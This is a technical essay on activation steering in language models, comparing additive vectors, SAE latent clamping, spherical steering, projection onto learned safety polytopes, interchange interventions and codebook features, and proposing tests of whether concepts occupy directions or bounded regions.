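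Researchers often clamp an SAE latent instead. *AxBench* (2025), a steering benchmark, sets the latent's strength z to a multiple α of m, the highest strength observed for that latent. It then decodes the result and adds back the SAE's reconstruction error. Most terms cancel, which leaves

x + (αm − z)v,

where v is the latent's decoder vector. If the latent was off, z is zero and clamping adds αm·v, the same vector for every such activation. Most latents are off on most tokens, so clamping a latent is usually additive steering under another name. *AxBench* also tried raising the strength only where it was below the target, and found no significant difference. That is unsurprising, since the two versions differ only where the latent is already above its target.

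Clamping sets the latent's strength in the decoder, but encoding the new activation may give a different strength. For example, the earlier latent has w = (1, 1), b = −1 and v = (0.96, 0.28). At (−3, 0) its score is −4, so it is off. Clamping its strength to 3 moves the activation to (−0.12, 0.84), where the score is −0.28, so the latent is still off.

Some variants can only change a latent that is already active. To make a model forget selected knowledge, *Don't Forget It!* (2025) clamps a latent only where its strength is above zero. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) multiplies the strengths of chosen latents by a factor, so a strength of zero stays zero. Both methods suit removing or adjusting a concept better than introducing one. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) introduces one by holding refusal latents at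 high values so that the model refuses more unsafe prompts.

The choice of latent also matters. *Steering LLMs?* used labelled datasets to help label latents, and SAE steering then did substantially better on *AxBench* than originally reported, though still worse than prompting.

We can also clamp many latents at once. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a method for clinical recordings that sets a growing share of the latents to their mean values in a target group, such as normal recordings. As the share grows, the method tracks both the concept to be changed and others that should stay the same. Setting every latent this way gives every input the target group's mean reconstruction, which is close to replacing the activation with a centroid.

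### Fixing the angle or the length

Later layers rescale their inputs, so an activation's angle may matter more than its length. Adding a vector changes both. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) separates the two effects by comparing six operations. For an activation x, let r be its length, s a steering direction of length one, and p the direction of the part of x perpendicular to s. The concept score is the cosine of the angle between x and s, and γ is its target value.

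| Operation | New activation | Keeps each length? | Gives every token the same cosine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed addition | x + αs | no | no |
| Renormalised addition | x + αs, rescaled to length r | yes | no |
| Matched addition | x + αs, with α chosen for each token | no | yes |
| Spherical steering | r(γs + √(1 − γ²) p) | yes | yes |
| Fixed rotation | x turned toward s by a set angle | yes | no |
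| Scaled spherical steering | βr(γs + √(1 − γ²) p) | no | yes |

If the token's cosine is c before steering, matched addition needs

α = r(γ√(1 − c²)/√(1 − γ²) − c).

For example, let x = (3, 4), s = (1, 0) and γ = 0.8. Then r is 5, c is 0.6 and α is about 2.33, so matched addition gives about (5.33, 4), while spherical steering gives (4, 3). The results point in the same direction, but matched addition leaves the second coordinate at 4, while spherical steering reduces it to 3 to keep the length at 5.

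Aparin and Gaintseva tested truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment (two datasets) in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They steered every token at a layer three quarters of the way through each model. Linear probes lost at most about one percentage point of accuracy when they rescaled every activation to length one, and probes given only the length did little better than chance. The linearly readable information about these concepts is therefore in the angle.

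The table shows the effect of raising the target cosine, with the original length (β = 1) and with a length 20% greater. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, and a ratio of 1 means that steering did not worsen those predictions. Task change is the average improvement in the target behaviour, in percentage points.

| Target cosine | Perplexity ratio, β = 1 | Perplexity ratio, β = 1.2 | Task change, β = 1 | Task change, β = 1.2 |
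|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | +1.6 | +0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | +6.0 | +6.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | +6.7 | +7.3 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | +3.5 | +4.8 |

They conclude that the angle controls the concept and the length controls stability. Longer activations do help at a cosine of 0.7, but perplexity is still 84 times its normal level, which makes the model useless. Nearly all of the benefit of steering was available at a cosine of 0.3, where length made almost no difference.

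They explain this by saying that a longer activation has more room for information besides the concept. I find this hard to reconcile with the formula, because β scales the concept and everything else by the same factor, so a layer that rescales its input to a fixed length receives the same input with or without β.

Length could also matter because each later layer adds its own output to the stream, and the longer the activation is, the less those additions change its angle.

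Keeping the activation's original length didn't prevent damage by itself. Fixed addition and its renormalised version behaved similarly, while fixed rotation, which also keeps the length, raised perplexity far more at strong settings. A different weakness of fixed addition is that its effect on the angle depends on the activation's original length. At the steered layer, activation lengths at the final prompt token typically varied by 6 to 9% in the Llama and Qwen models but by 53% in Gemma, so the same α can have a mild effect on one Gemma token and a severe effect on another.

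Aparin and Gaintseva also tested how much the rest of the activation matters. They kept the length and the cosine fixed and rotated only the perpendicular part, by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), which raised perplexity by a further 22 to 23%. An intervention can therefore reach its target score exactly and still make the model's predictions worse by changing the part of the activation it was supposed to leave alone.

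Fixing the cosine puts every activation on the surface of a cone around s, which suits a cone-shaped region. But it doesn't bring the activations together around the cone, so it generally can't move them all into a small region on one side.

### Moving to the nearest permitted point

If we know a region's boundary, we can move each activation only as far as needed. One example is the square from the first section, where x₁ is between 2 and 4 and x₂ is between −1 and 1.

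| Start | Nearest point in the square | Vector added |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| (3, 4) | (3, 1) | (0, −3) |
| (6, 3) | (4, 1) | (−2, −2) |
| (3, 0) | (3, 0) | (0, 0) |

No two of these inputs need the same vector, and the one already inside doesn't move. With a single face a·x ≤ b, the nearest point is

x − max(0, a·x − b) a/‖a‖²,

so every activation on the wrong side moves in the same direction, by a different amount. The direction starts to vary once there are several faces, because different activations violate different ones.

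This projection guarantees that the activation is in the region and changes it as little as possible. But it leaves activations on the boundary, where a small error can move them back outside and natural examples may be rare. It can also send different inputs to the same point. For example, (6, 3) and (7, 5) both end up at the corner (4, 1).

Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, applied the idea to harmful replies. They first pass an activation through a linear layer and a ReLU, which gives a list f of 16,384 non-negative features. The safe set consists of the activations that satisfy

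aₖ·f ≤ bₖ for every face k.

They learn the faces from examples labelled safe or unsafe. Training pushes each safe example inside every face by a margin, but each unsafe example outside only one face. This is usually the face the example violates most, though the algorithm reassigns some examples at random so that they aren't all assigned to a few faces. For the attack experiments, they labelled every token in an unsafe reply "unsafe", including harmless ones.

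The safe set is a polytope in feature space. In activation space its boundaries are also made of flat pieces, but the ReLU can bend them inward, so the set may not be convex and there is no simple formula for the nearest safe activation. Before each new token, Chen and colleagues instead take 100 gradient steps on a loss that penalises both large changes and violations of the polytope's constraints. This only approximates the nearest safe activation, and the steps can end with the activation still outside the set.

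They trained the faces on part of the data from the three most effective of nine kinds of attack, then tested three models against all nine. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, steered | MMLU, undefended | MMLU, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 12.92% | 0.26% | 45.8% | 45.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 55.77% | 3.25% | 63.4% | 63.3% |
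| Qwen2-1.5B | 27.57% | 11.81% | 52.7% | 52.7% |

Almost all of Qwen's remaining failures come from one adaptive attack, which succeeded every time with or without the defence. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that many attacks on Ministral produced incoherent replies. Such replies are unlikely to count as successful attacks, so Ministral's low attack success rate partly reflects this incoherence, although the model still answered ordinary prompts well.

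The results are weaker evidence that safety is a polytope in activation space. When Chen and colleagues removed the ReLU layer and fitted flat faces directly to Ministral's activations, attacks succeeded 51.5% of the time on average across seven methods. The average was 47.9% with no defense, so the plain polytope gave no protection. In Qwen, the plain polytope worked slightly better than the version with the ReLU layer.

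A simpler method used the same boundary but replaced each token the polytope flagged as unsafe with "Sorry". It stopped nearly all attacks on Llama and Ministral, but Ministral's MMLU score fell to 28.5%. The main advantage of moving the activation instead was that false alarms did less harm.

Accurate detection wasn't enough for good steering. An ordinary neural classifier separated safe from unsafe activations in Llama with 97% accuracy, compared with 91% for the polytope. But when the classifier was used for steering, one gradient-based attack still succeeded 27% of the time, compared with 0.4% for the polytope.

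### Copying from another input

We often have examples of a concept but no idea where its boundary lies. An interchange intervention uses an example directly, like the swaps in the RAVEL and MCQA tests. It puts an activation y from a source input that has the concept in place of the activation x from a base input, at a chosen layer and token. A partial version is

x − Px + Py,

where P picks out the part to copy and the rest of x stays.

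If y was in the region, a full copy of it is also in the region, whatever the region's shape. The model also really produces this value, whereas almost surely no prompt produces a shifted activation. The network's overall state can still be new, because the tokens around the copied activation come from a different text.

Copying y also copies information about the context it came from. Suppose we want a model to treat a hotel as being in Rome, and we copy the activation for "Rome" from a sentence about an ancient siege. The copy may bring in associations with war and antiquity, and it overwrites whatever the model had stored about the hotel at that position. A better source is the same hotel sentence with only the city changed to Rome.

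The nearest example in a large collection may not be a substitute for such a matched pair. In the 4,096-dimensional example, a typical member of the target cluster is about 86 away from a source activation. The nearest of a thousand members would still be about 85 away, because nearly all the variation is unrelated to our input. Real activations have more structure, so a search could do better if activations for inputs on similar topics lie close together.

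Copying only part of a source activation keeps more of the base input but loses the guarantee that some input produces the resulting activation. For example, suppose natural activations always have x₂ = x₁. Copying only the first coordinate from (5, 5) into (1, 1) gives (5, 1), which no input produces. Averaging several sources before copying cancels much of their context, but the result is a centroid, which also lacks that guarantee.

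The copied part can also be a set of SAE latents. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) describes finding the latents that encode a property such as obesity in a group of source inputs, then making the corresponding change in the base input's latents. This version passes on the SAE's reconstruction plus the change, so it loses whatever the SAE failed to capture. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders* avoids this by adding only the difference between the edited and unedited reconstructions to the original activation.

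### Restricting the network to a set of codes

All these methods have to find a suitable target in a continuous space. Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, changed the network so that only a finite number of targets exist. They inserted a codebook, a list of learned vectors called codes, after attention heads or feedforward layers. For each activation a, the codebook

1. computes the cosine between a and every code,
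2. picks the k codes with the highest cosines, and
3. passes on the sum of those codes in place of a.

Suppose the codes are (3, 0), (0, 2) and (−1, −1), and k is 2. The activation (2, 1) is closest in angle to the first two codes, so the output is their sum, (3, 2). The activations (4, 2) and (1, 2) give the same output. Each combination of codes thus maps a cone of inputs to a single point. With k = 8 and 10,000 codes, a codebook can transmit about 91 bits, whereas a vector of 1,024 four-bit numbers holds 4,096 bits.

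To steer, we replace one or more of the chosen codes. The result is always a sum of codes that the later layers were trained to use, and we don't have to tune a strength. But we lose all the information in the replaced codes, and we can't choose a value between two codes.

Tamkin and colleagues first tested this on an artificial language generated by a machine with 100 states, which moved at random from each state to one of ten others. A four-layer transformer learned to predict the digits of the state numbers. In a version with k = 1, they found codes that stood for particular states. Replacing those codes in the feedforward layers with the codes for another state moved the model's predictions almost entirely to that state's successors. Replacing them in only one feedforward layer had much less effect. However, this version, which gave the cleanest control, produced valid transitions only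 64% of the time, against 97% for the original network.

They then fine-tuned a 410-million-parameter language model on Wikipedia articles, with codebooks on its attention heads and k = 8. They looked for codes that were active on more than half the tokens of a passage and seemed to represent its topic. The table shows how often the generated text mentioned the topic.

| Topic | Unsteered | One code replaced per codebook | All eight replaced |
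|---|---|---|---|
| Video game | 2.5% | 55.0% | 75.0% |
| Football | 7.5% | 47.5% | 95.0% |
| Film | 27.5% | 42.5% | 90.0% |
| Song | 20.0% | 32.5% | 85.0% |

The codes clearly influence the topic, but the measure is easy to satisfy. It searches for keywords, and the only keyword for video games was "game". There was also no comparison with adding a vector to the same model.

A larger problem is that Tamkin and colleagues are, as they acknowledge, interpreting a new network. When they froze the original language model and trained only the codebooks, next-token accuracy was 31%, so they had to retrain the model with the codebooks in place. Retraining raised accuracy to about 46%, which is close to that of an ordinary model with 160 million parameters but below the 50.5% of the same model without codebooks. The codebook model also ran at about half the original speed. Their success therefore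 shows that a language model can learn to work with points, but it gives little evidence about whether ordinary models store concepts that way.

Later work has used discrete codes without inserting them into the network's computation. *REAL* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) leaves the language model frozen and trains a separate autoencoder on each attention head. The autoencoder compresses the head's activation, splits the result into eight segments, and matches each segment to the nearest of 32 codes. Two small models then learn which sequences of codes are typical of truthful and untruthful answers. A head is judged more relevant the better these models can tell the two kinds of answer apart.

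Zhan and colleagues still steer by adding a vector, a difference of means, to the most relevant heads, and they add it more strongly where the relevance score is higher. Their headline gain of 81.5% on a truthfulness test, for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, is measured against an older method that chooses heads with linear probes. The older method lowered accuracy from 40.2% to 24.5%, while *REAL* raised it to 44.4%, a gain of about four percentage points over no steering. The codes seem useful for deciding where to steer, but the experiment doesn't test steering by setting a code.

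### A choice for one bounded region

Suppose activations have three coordinates, and a concept is present when the first two are within 1 of (3, 0) and the third is between −6 and 6. The third coordinate holds the topic of the text, which we want to keep. We want to steer two inputs, (0, 2, 5) and (1, −2, −5), and we have one example of the concept, (3.2, 0.3, 1).

| Operation | First input becomes | Second input becomes | In the region? |
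|---|---|---|---|
| Add (3, 0, 0) | (3, 2, 5) | (4, −2, −5) | neither |
| Clamp x₁ to 3 | (3, 2, 5) | (3, −2, −5) | neither |
| Spherical steering along x₁, γ = 0.6 | (3.23, 1.60, 4.00) | (3.29, −1.63, −4.07) | neither |
| Move to the nearest point | (2.17, 0.55, 5) | (2.29, −0.71, −5) | both, on the edge |
| Copy x₁ and x₂ from the example | (3.2, 0.3, 5) | (3.2, 0.3, −5) | both |
| Copy the whole example | (3.2, 0.3, 1) | (3.2, 0.3, 1) | both |

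If we know the boundary, moving to the nearest point in the region is the best choice here. It keeps the topic and some of the difference between the inputs in the first two coordinates. Aiming for a slightly smaller region, say within 0.8 of (3, 0), would keep the activations off the edge. If we have only the example but know which two coordinates carry the concept, copying those two also keeps the topic, but it makes the inputs identical in those coordinates.

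If we don't know which coordinates matter, only copying all of them is sure to work, but that erases the topic. We would then need a separate example for each topic, one with a third coordinate near 5 and another with it near −5.

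## How can one test whether a concept is a direction or a region?

The best way to steer toward a concept depends on the shape of its region, which researchers rarely know in advance. No single experiment can determine that shape. For example, a bounded region can look like a halfspace if all the examples outside it lie on one side. The table lists five tests, roughly in order of increasing effort.

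| Test | Prediction if directional | Prediction if bounded | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit flat and curved boundaries | both work equally well on new examples | curved boundaries work better | too few examples; several separate clusters |
| Describe activations by sums and by clusters | sums fit better | clusters fit better | a few directions hold most of the variance |
| Add a vector at increasing strength | the concept rises and levels off | the concept rises and then falls | general damage to the model |
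| Add a vector from many starting points | the same change everywhere | success depends on the start | a poor vector, layer or strength |
| Compare addition with interpolation | addition works better | interpolation works better | unequal displacement |

### Flat and curved boundaries

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced concept activation vectors for image classifiers. The method fits a flat boundary between one layer's activations for images that show a concept, such as stripes, and its activations for random images. The concept activation vector v is perpendicular to this boundary and points toward the side with the concept images.

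To find out whether the network uses stripes to recognise zebras, they compute how fast the zebra score h rises as an activation x moves along v:

∇h(x)·v.

Their final measure is the share of zebra images for which this number is positive. Any two sets of images produce a vector, even two random sets. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random images, and reject the concept unless the share consistently differs from one half. This guards against meaningless vectors but doesn't reveal the concept's shape, because a tiny step toward either a ball or a halfspace can raise the zebra score.

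*Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) allows the boundary to curve. Its motivating example has four animals, which we can place at the corners of a square: tigers at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). A flat boundary can separate any one animal from the other three, but not the striped animals from the plain ones, because the line from tigers to zebras crosses the line from lions to cows.

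Their method measures how close an activation is to examples with and without the concept. With a Gaussian kernel, the closeness of two activations x and y is

K(x, y) = exp(−γ²‖x − y‖²),

where γ controls how quickly closeness fades with distance. The concept density at x is its average closeness to the positive examples minus its average closeness to the negative ones. With γ = 1, the density is about 0.48 at the tigers and zebras, −0.48 at the lions and cows, and 0 at the centre of the square. To draw the boundary itself, Crabbé and van der Schaar use a support vector classifier, which needs to store only some of the examples.

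The gradient of the density gives a local concept vector, which can point in a different direction at each activation. If we replace the Gaussian kernel with the dot product x·y, the gradient is the same everywhere and equals the difference of means.

The experiments covered three networks, which classified handwritten digits, heartbeats and bird species. Each concept had 200 positive and 200 negative examples for training and 100 others for testing. Curved boundaries were substantially more accurate than flat ones, especially in the later layers. In the last layer before the bird classifier's output, the curved boundaries averaged 93% accuracy over 112 concepts.

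A second comparison is less informative because the two methods measure different quantities. Crabbé and van der Schaar calculated the share of each class that the curved classifier placed in the concept's region. Its correlation with the share that people had labelled as having the concept was 1.00 for digits, 0.99 for heartbeats and 0.86 for birds. The measure from Kim and colleagues had correlations of 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52 with the labelled share, but it estimates how the concept affects a class's score. A fairer baseline would be the share of each class that a flat boundary places on the concept's side.

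Adding a vector can still work even when a curved boundary fits the concept much better than a flat one. Suppose the striped region consists of two quarter-planes, one where both coordinates are positive and one where both are negative. No flat boundary fits this region, but adding a large multiple of (1, 1) moves all four animals into the first quarter-plane. The classifier test can show that a concept isn't a single halfspace, but it can't show whether the region is bounded.

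### Why sample size matters

In d dimensions, a flat boundary can separate any d + 1 points in general position, however we label them. To see why, give each point xᵢ a label yᵢ of 1 or −1 and look for a vector w and a constant b such that

w·xᵢ + b = yᵢ for every i.

The d + 1 equations have d + 1 unknowns (the d entries of w, plus b), and they have a solution because the points are in general position. In the plane, a solution exists for any three points that don't lie on a line, but it may not exist for four, as the four animals show.

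If a model has 4,096-dimensional activations, a linear probe can perfectly separate 4,097 examples even if we label them by tossing a coin. Half of all possible labellings of 8,194 examples are still separable, by a theorem of Thomas Cover. We therefore learn nothing about the concept from perfect accuracy on a few hundred training examples.

Accuracy on held-out examples is much more informative than accuracy on the training examples. As a check, one can retrain the classifier on shuffled labels, and its held-out accuracy should fall to chance. The held-out examples should use different topics and sentence templates from the training examples, or the classifier may succeed by recognising a template. With only 100 held-out examples, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of 3 percentage points.

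Curved boundaries can overfit. On the digits, one kernel that Crabbé and van der Schaar tried fitted the training examples perfectly but did worse than the Gaussian kernel on new ones. A small sample can also put a flat boundary at a disadvantage, because the classifier has to estimate thousands of weights. If repeating the comparison with more examples closes the gap between the two classifiers, the shortage of data probably caused it.

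### Do clusters or sums describe the activations better?

Another approach is to compare how well k-means clustering and an SAE describe the activations as a whole. K-means replaces each activation with the nearest of a fixed number of centroids, while an SAE replaces it with a sum of several vectors. Centroids should do well if the activations mostly form separate clumps, and sums should do better if the activations mostly combine independent directions.

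In an informal experiment posted on a forum, a researcher used k-means to cluster the 512-dimensional activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model. With roughly 4,000 or 16,000 clusters, k-means explained 72 to 87% of the variance. Basic sparse autoencoders (SAEs) of the same size performed comparably, but better SAEs often exceeded 90%. The researcher concluded that the result was evidence neither for nor against SAEs.

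The first version of the post had reported that clustering explained up to 90% of the variance, which only SAEs with more than 100 active latents could match. A reader who couldn't reproduce this helped find the cause, which was that the two sets of figures used different definitions of explained variance. One divides the total squared error by the total variance, while the other calculates the ratio for each activation and then averages the ratios. Suppose two activations have squared distances of 1 and 100 from the mean, and a description has a squared error of 0.5 on each. The description explains 99% of the variance by the first definition and only 75% by the second.

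The same reader had already tried clustering on GPT-2, where 3,072 clusters explained about 87% of the variance and an SAE with 32 active latents explained about 95%. The comparison favors the SAE, because identifying 32 active latents out of 3,072 takes about 250 bits, not counting their strengths, while identifying one of 3,072 clusters takes less than 12. A reader also expected clustering to do worse in larger models, where an activation may belong to several clusters at once.

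The researcher also got 70 to 85% of variance explained on random data, but hadn't checked the code. If the random data varied equally in all 512 dimensions, 16,384 clusters could explain at most about 4% of the variance, by a standard result in information theory. Explaining 70% would require most of the variance to lie in a few directions.

Real activations often have this property. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction held 70 to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models, because a few coordinates take enormous values at certain tokens. A description can score well by capturing this direction and little else. If the direction holds a share w₁ of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

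unexplained share of the rest ≈ reported unexplained share / (1 − w₁).

In Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. Leaving out the first token of each text reduced that direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but only to 99.7% in Qwen. A comparison of clusters with sums should therefore remove the dominant direction before calculating the scores.

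Good reconstruction doesn't show that a description is correct either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four SAE designs on an artificial dataset with known features, and found that three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2026) found that SAEs often reconstruct the activations of untrained models about as well as those of trained ones.

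Predicting new combinations is a more useful test for a single concept. We could measure the average activations for calm English, angry English and calm French text, then predict the average for angry French text by adding the difference between the two English averages to the calm French one. If anger is a direction, the sum should be close to the measured average. It will miss if angry French text has its own cluster elsewhere. Even a successful prediction wouldn't show that later layers use the sum.

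### Increasing the strength

Interventions test how later layers use an activation. As the strength α of the added vector increases, a concept that occupies a halfspace should appear and stay, while one that occupies a bounded region should appear and then vanish.

Almost any strong intervention eventually harms a model, which makes it difficult to test for a region. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) tested steering strengths from 0 to 0.5 in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Accuracy on common-sense and mathematics questions rose at first but had begun to fall by 0.5, which the paper attributes to distorted representations. Accuracy falls whenever the model's reasoning suffers, so these results don't show whether steering left a region or caused general damage.

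Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyse a simplified model in which a single word's probability also rises and then falls, although there is no bounded region. The probability rises while the word's score grows faster than the average growth rate of all tokens' scores, weighted by their current probabilities. As α grows, this average can only increase, because its derivative is the variance of the rates. Once the average exceeds the word's own rate, the word's probability falls.

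Suppose there are three possible words. The score of "fine" stays at 4, the score of "happy" is 2 + α, and the score of "ecstatic" is −4 + 2α.

| α | "happy" | "happy" or "ecstatic" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 4 | 79% | 89% |
| 8 | 12% | over 99% |

Someone who measured only the word "happy" might conclude that steering had overshot a bounded region, even though the model expresses more happiness at every step. The measure should therefore cover the whole concept.

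To check whether a concept fades because the model is generally damaged, we can add random vectors of the same length and measure fluency and performance on unrelated tasks. If these decline at the same strengths, we learn little about the concept from its fading. But random vectors usually disturb later layers less than feature directions do, so this control can understate the damage. Vectors of the same length for unrelated concepts are a better control. If the target concept fades at strengths where these vectors leave the model working normally, that suggests the concept is a bounded region.

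Comparing inputs with different starting scores can also help show whether a concept disappears because the input has left a region or because the push itself did damage. Suppose again that a concept is present between 4 and 6 on a line. An input that starts at 0 loses the concept when α passes 6, and one that starts at −3 loses it when α passes 9, so both curves fall at 6 if we plot the concept against the final position. If damage depends on the size of the push instead, both curves fall at the same α, and therefore at different final positions.

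### Changing the starting point

One test is to add the same vector to many inputs and compare the effects. The readout should change by the same amount for every input if the concept is a direction with a linear readout. If the concept is a bounded region, the vector should reach it from some starting points and miss it from others. On a curve, such as the circle of weekdays, the same vector can even move some inputs backward.

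*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a 2025 thesis by Joschka Braun, measured this variation on 36 datasets of two-choice questions about a chatbot's behaviour and personality. Braun steered Llama-2-7B-Chat with difference-of-means vectors and recorded whether the desired answer's score rose relative to the other answer's. It fell for about a third of the questions, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

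Two properties of the training activations predicted steering success: how closely each pair's activation difference agreed with the average difference, and how well the two groups separated along the steering vector. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when one direction approximates a nonlinear behaviour poorly. Changing the training prompts didn't solve the problem. Vectors from seven kinds of prompt performed similarly, although the cosine similarities between them ranged from 0.07 to 0.86.

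Low agreement can also occur when the concept is a direction. Suppose each pair's difference is the same concept vector of length 1 plus an unrelated vector of length 3 in a random direction. The typical cosine between a pair's difference and the concept vector is then only 1/√10 ≈ 0.32, even though adding the concept vector strengthens the concept equally for every input.

Low agreement between the individual differences also shortens their average, the steering vector, because differences that point in different directions partly cancel. The average individual difference was about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable datasets, and more than four times as long for the least steerable. Braun applied the same multipliers to all the vectors, so the least steerable datasets were steered less strongly. This could explain weak effects, but not why about half of the answers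 in some datasets moved the wrong way.

Braun also found that flat boundaries could separate the two groups even in datasets where steering did poorly. But this test used 1,000 activations in 4,096 dimensions and measured separation on the same activations used to fit the boundaries. With fewer activations than dimensions, a flat boundary could almost certainly separate the two groups however the activations were labeled.

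Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, argue that many apparent failures of rank-1 steering, which adds multiples of one vector, come from an inadequate search. They studied 20 concepts in three models with 2 to 70 billion parameters and found that the best layer varied widely between concepts. A test at one fixed layer can therefore make a steerable concept look unsteerable. Searching only the 15 layers where activation differences agreed most reduced the average number of trials needed to get within 5% of the best result from 13.7 to 8.2, but noticeably worsened results for 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept.

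They also measured whether the concept's direction turns from one input to the next. For each concept, they applied five pairs of contrasting prompts to 100 questions, which gave 500 activation differences. They define granularity as

average cosine within a question / average cosine over all pairs of differences.

If the differences have an average cosine of 0.6 within a question but 0.3 overall, the granularity is 2. Different prompts then give fairly similar directions for any one question, but the direction changes between questions. Higher granularity was correlated with worse steering even after a long search (r = −0.46). We would expect this from regions or curves, but the correlation accounts for only about a fifth of the variation.

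Granularity shows that the direction turns, but not where it points. If a concept draws activations toward a centroid μ, the difference between an activation with the concept and its partner x without it should be roughly

β(μ − x),

where β is the fraction of the distance covered. We could test this by checking whether the difference shrinks or reverses as x moves toward and past μ along various directions. A directional concept predicts no such relationship. However, random noise in x also appears in the difference with the opposite sign, which creates the same pattern. To avoid this, we could estimate the starting point from one prompt and the difference from another prompt pair for the same question.

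### Why readable concepts can resist steering

Even high accuracy from a linear classifier on held-out data doesn't show that adding a vector will work, because the model's later layers may not use the information the classifier relies on. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports that a linear probe identified a failure state in a medical question-answering model with more than 80% accuracy. With steering guided by the probe, the model's accuracy on the medical questions fell by 0.4 to 1.7 percentage points.

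Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, proposes a readout closer to what the model uses. The logit lens, which needs no training, applies the model's final output step to an activation from an earlier layer and checks whether the correct answer is the most likely token. Billa tested it on 24 families of questions with two possible answers each, in five models. The highest accuracy at any layer predicted how much a difference-of-means vector could raise the target answer's probability, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91.

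Part of that correlation comes from concepts where both numbers were near zero. Among concepts with a readout accuracy above 10%, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B but stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 in three other models.

Billa also trained a small nonlinear network to adjust each activation before the output step. For geography questions in Gemma-2-2B, accuracy was 100% with the adjustment and at most 28% without it. Billa interprets a large gap as evidence that the concept is present but encoded nonlinearly, and suggests three cases:

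- If both readouts fail, the concept isn't there yet and no steering method will work.
- If only the nonlinear readout succeeds, adding a difference of means will fail but a nonlinear method might work.
- If the output step succeeds by itself, adding a difference of means should work.

However, the gap doesn't distinguish regions from directions. Suppose a layer stores a concept along (0, 1), while the output step reads along (1, 0). The direct readout fails, but the small network can succeed just by rotating the activation, even though the concept is a direction. Billa's results point to this possibility, because a linear classifier was more than 93% accurate at every layer, including early layers where steering had no effect. The direct readout seems to measure whether a concept is already in the form that the output step uses.

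The best vector for reading a concept can also differ from the best vector to add for steering. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared these vectors for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. The two differed in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, and the best steering vectors were closer to the difference of means.

For example, suppose a concept adds (1, 1) to an activation, and the topic of the text shifts the second coordinate up or down by large amounts. Because the second coordinate is so noisy, the best classifier uses only the first, and its direction is (1, 0). Adding (1, 0) makes the classifier detect the concept, but it leaves out the increase in the second coordinate that natural examples have, so later layers may process the result as a change of topic.

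If adding a vector fails, that doesn't show that the concept is a region. The vector may be poor. Billa's vector for odd and even numbers ranked more than 13,000 other tokens above "odd". The layer may also be wrong. In Gemma-2-2B, steering toward "Paris" at layer 22 changed the continuation of "Big Ben is located in" to "the heart of Paris, France", but steering at layer 13 had no effect.

A useful check is to copy an entire activation from an example with the concept. If this also fails, the concept probably doesn't affect the output through that layer and token, so the failure of addition there isn't evidence about the concept's shape. If copying works but addition still fails after a thorough search, a bounded or curved region becomes more plausible.

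### A two-by-two experiment

The most direct test compares addition with interpolation. Shafran and colleagues did this for centroids, but they left the activations' shared offset in the vectors they added, and they didn't match the sizes of the changes. A better experiment would take one target from a directional method and one from a regional method, and apply both operations to each.

Let m be the mean activation for general text. The regional target is a cluster's centroid, μ. To get the directional target, we rescale the difference of means to the length of μ − m and add it to m. Each method gives a point p and a vector u = p − m, which excludes the shared offset m.

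Interpolation moves an activation x to

x + β(p − x).

Addition moves it the same distance, but always in the direction of u:

x + β‖p − x‖ u/‖u‖.

In the earlier 4,096-dimensional example, where typical sources are 80 from the centroid, both operations move each activation by 48 if β is 0.6, but only interpolation brings it inside the ball. If the concept is instead a halfspace that begins 40 units from m along u, addition succeeds because it raises the score by 48. Interpolation fails because it raises the score by only about 29, since much of its movement removes differences between inputs. For changes of equal size, interpolation should therefore work better if the concept is a ball, and addition if it is a halfspace.

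The table gives invented results for three concepts to illustrate what the experiment might show. Each number is the percentage of fluent replies that express the concept. For the mixed concept, the table also separates inputs that start near the target from those that start far away.

| Invented concept | Difference of means, added | Difference of means, interpolated | Centroid, added | Centroid, interpolated |
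|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directional | 82 | 57 | 78 | 55 |
| Regional | 21 | 66 | 24 | 79 |
| Mixed, all inputs | 51 | 52 | 48 | 53 |
| Mixed, near half | 80 | 46 | 75 | 48 |
| Mixed, far half | 22 | 58 | 21 | 58 |

For the directional concept, addition outperforms interpolation by 25 points with one target and 23 with the other, so the choice of target hardly matters. For the regional concept, interpolation outperforms addition by 45 and 55 points, and the centroid is a better target than the point from the difference of means, perhaps because the labelled examples came from several clusters.

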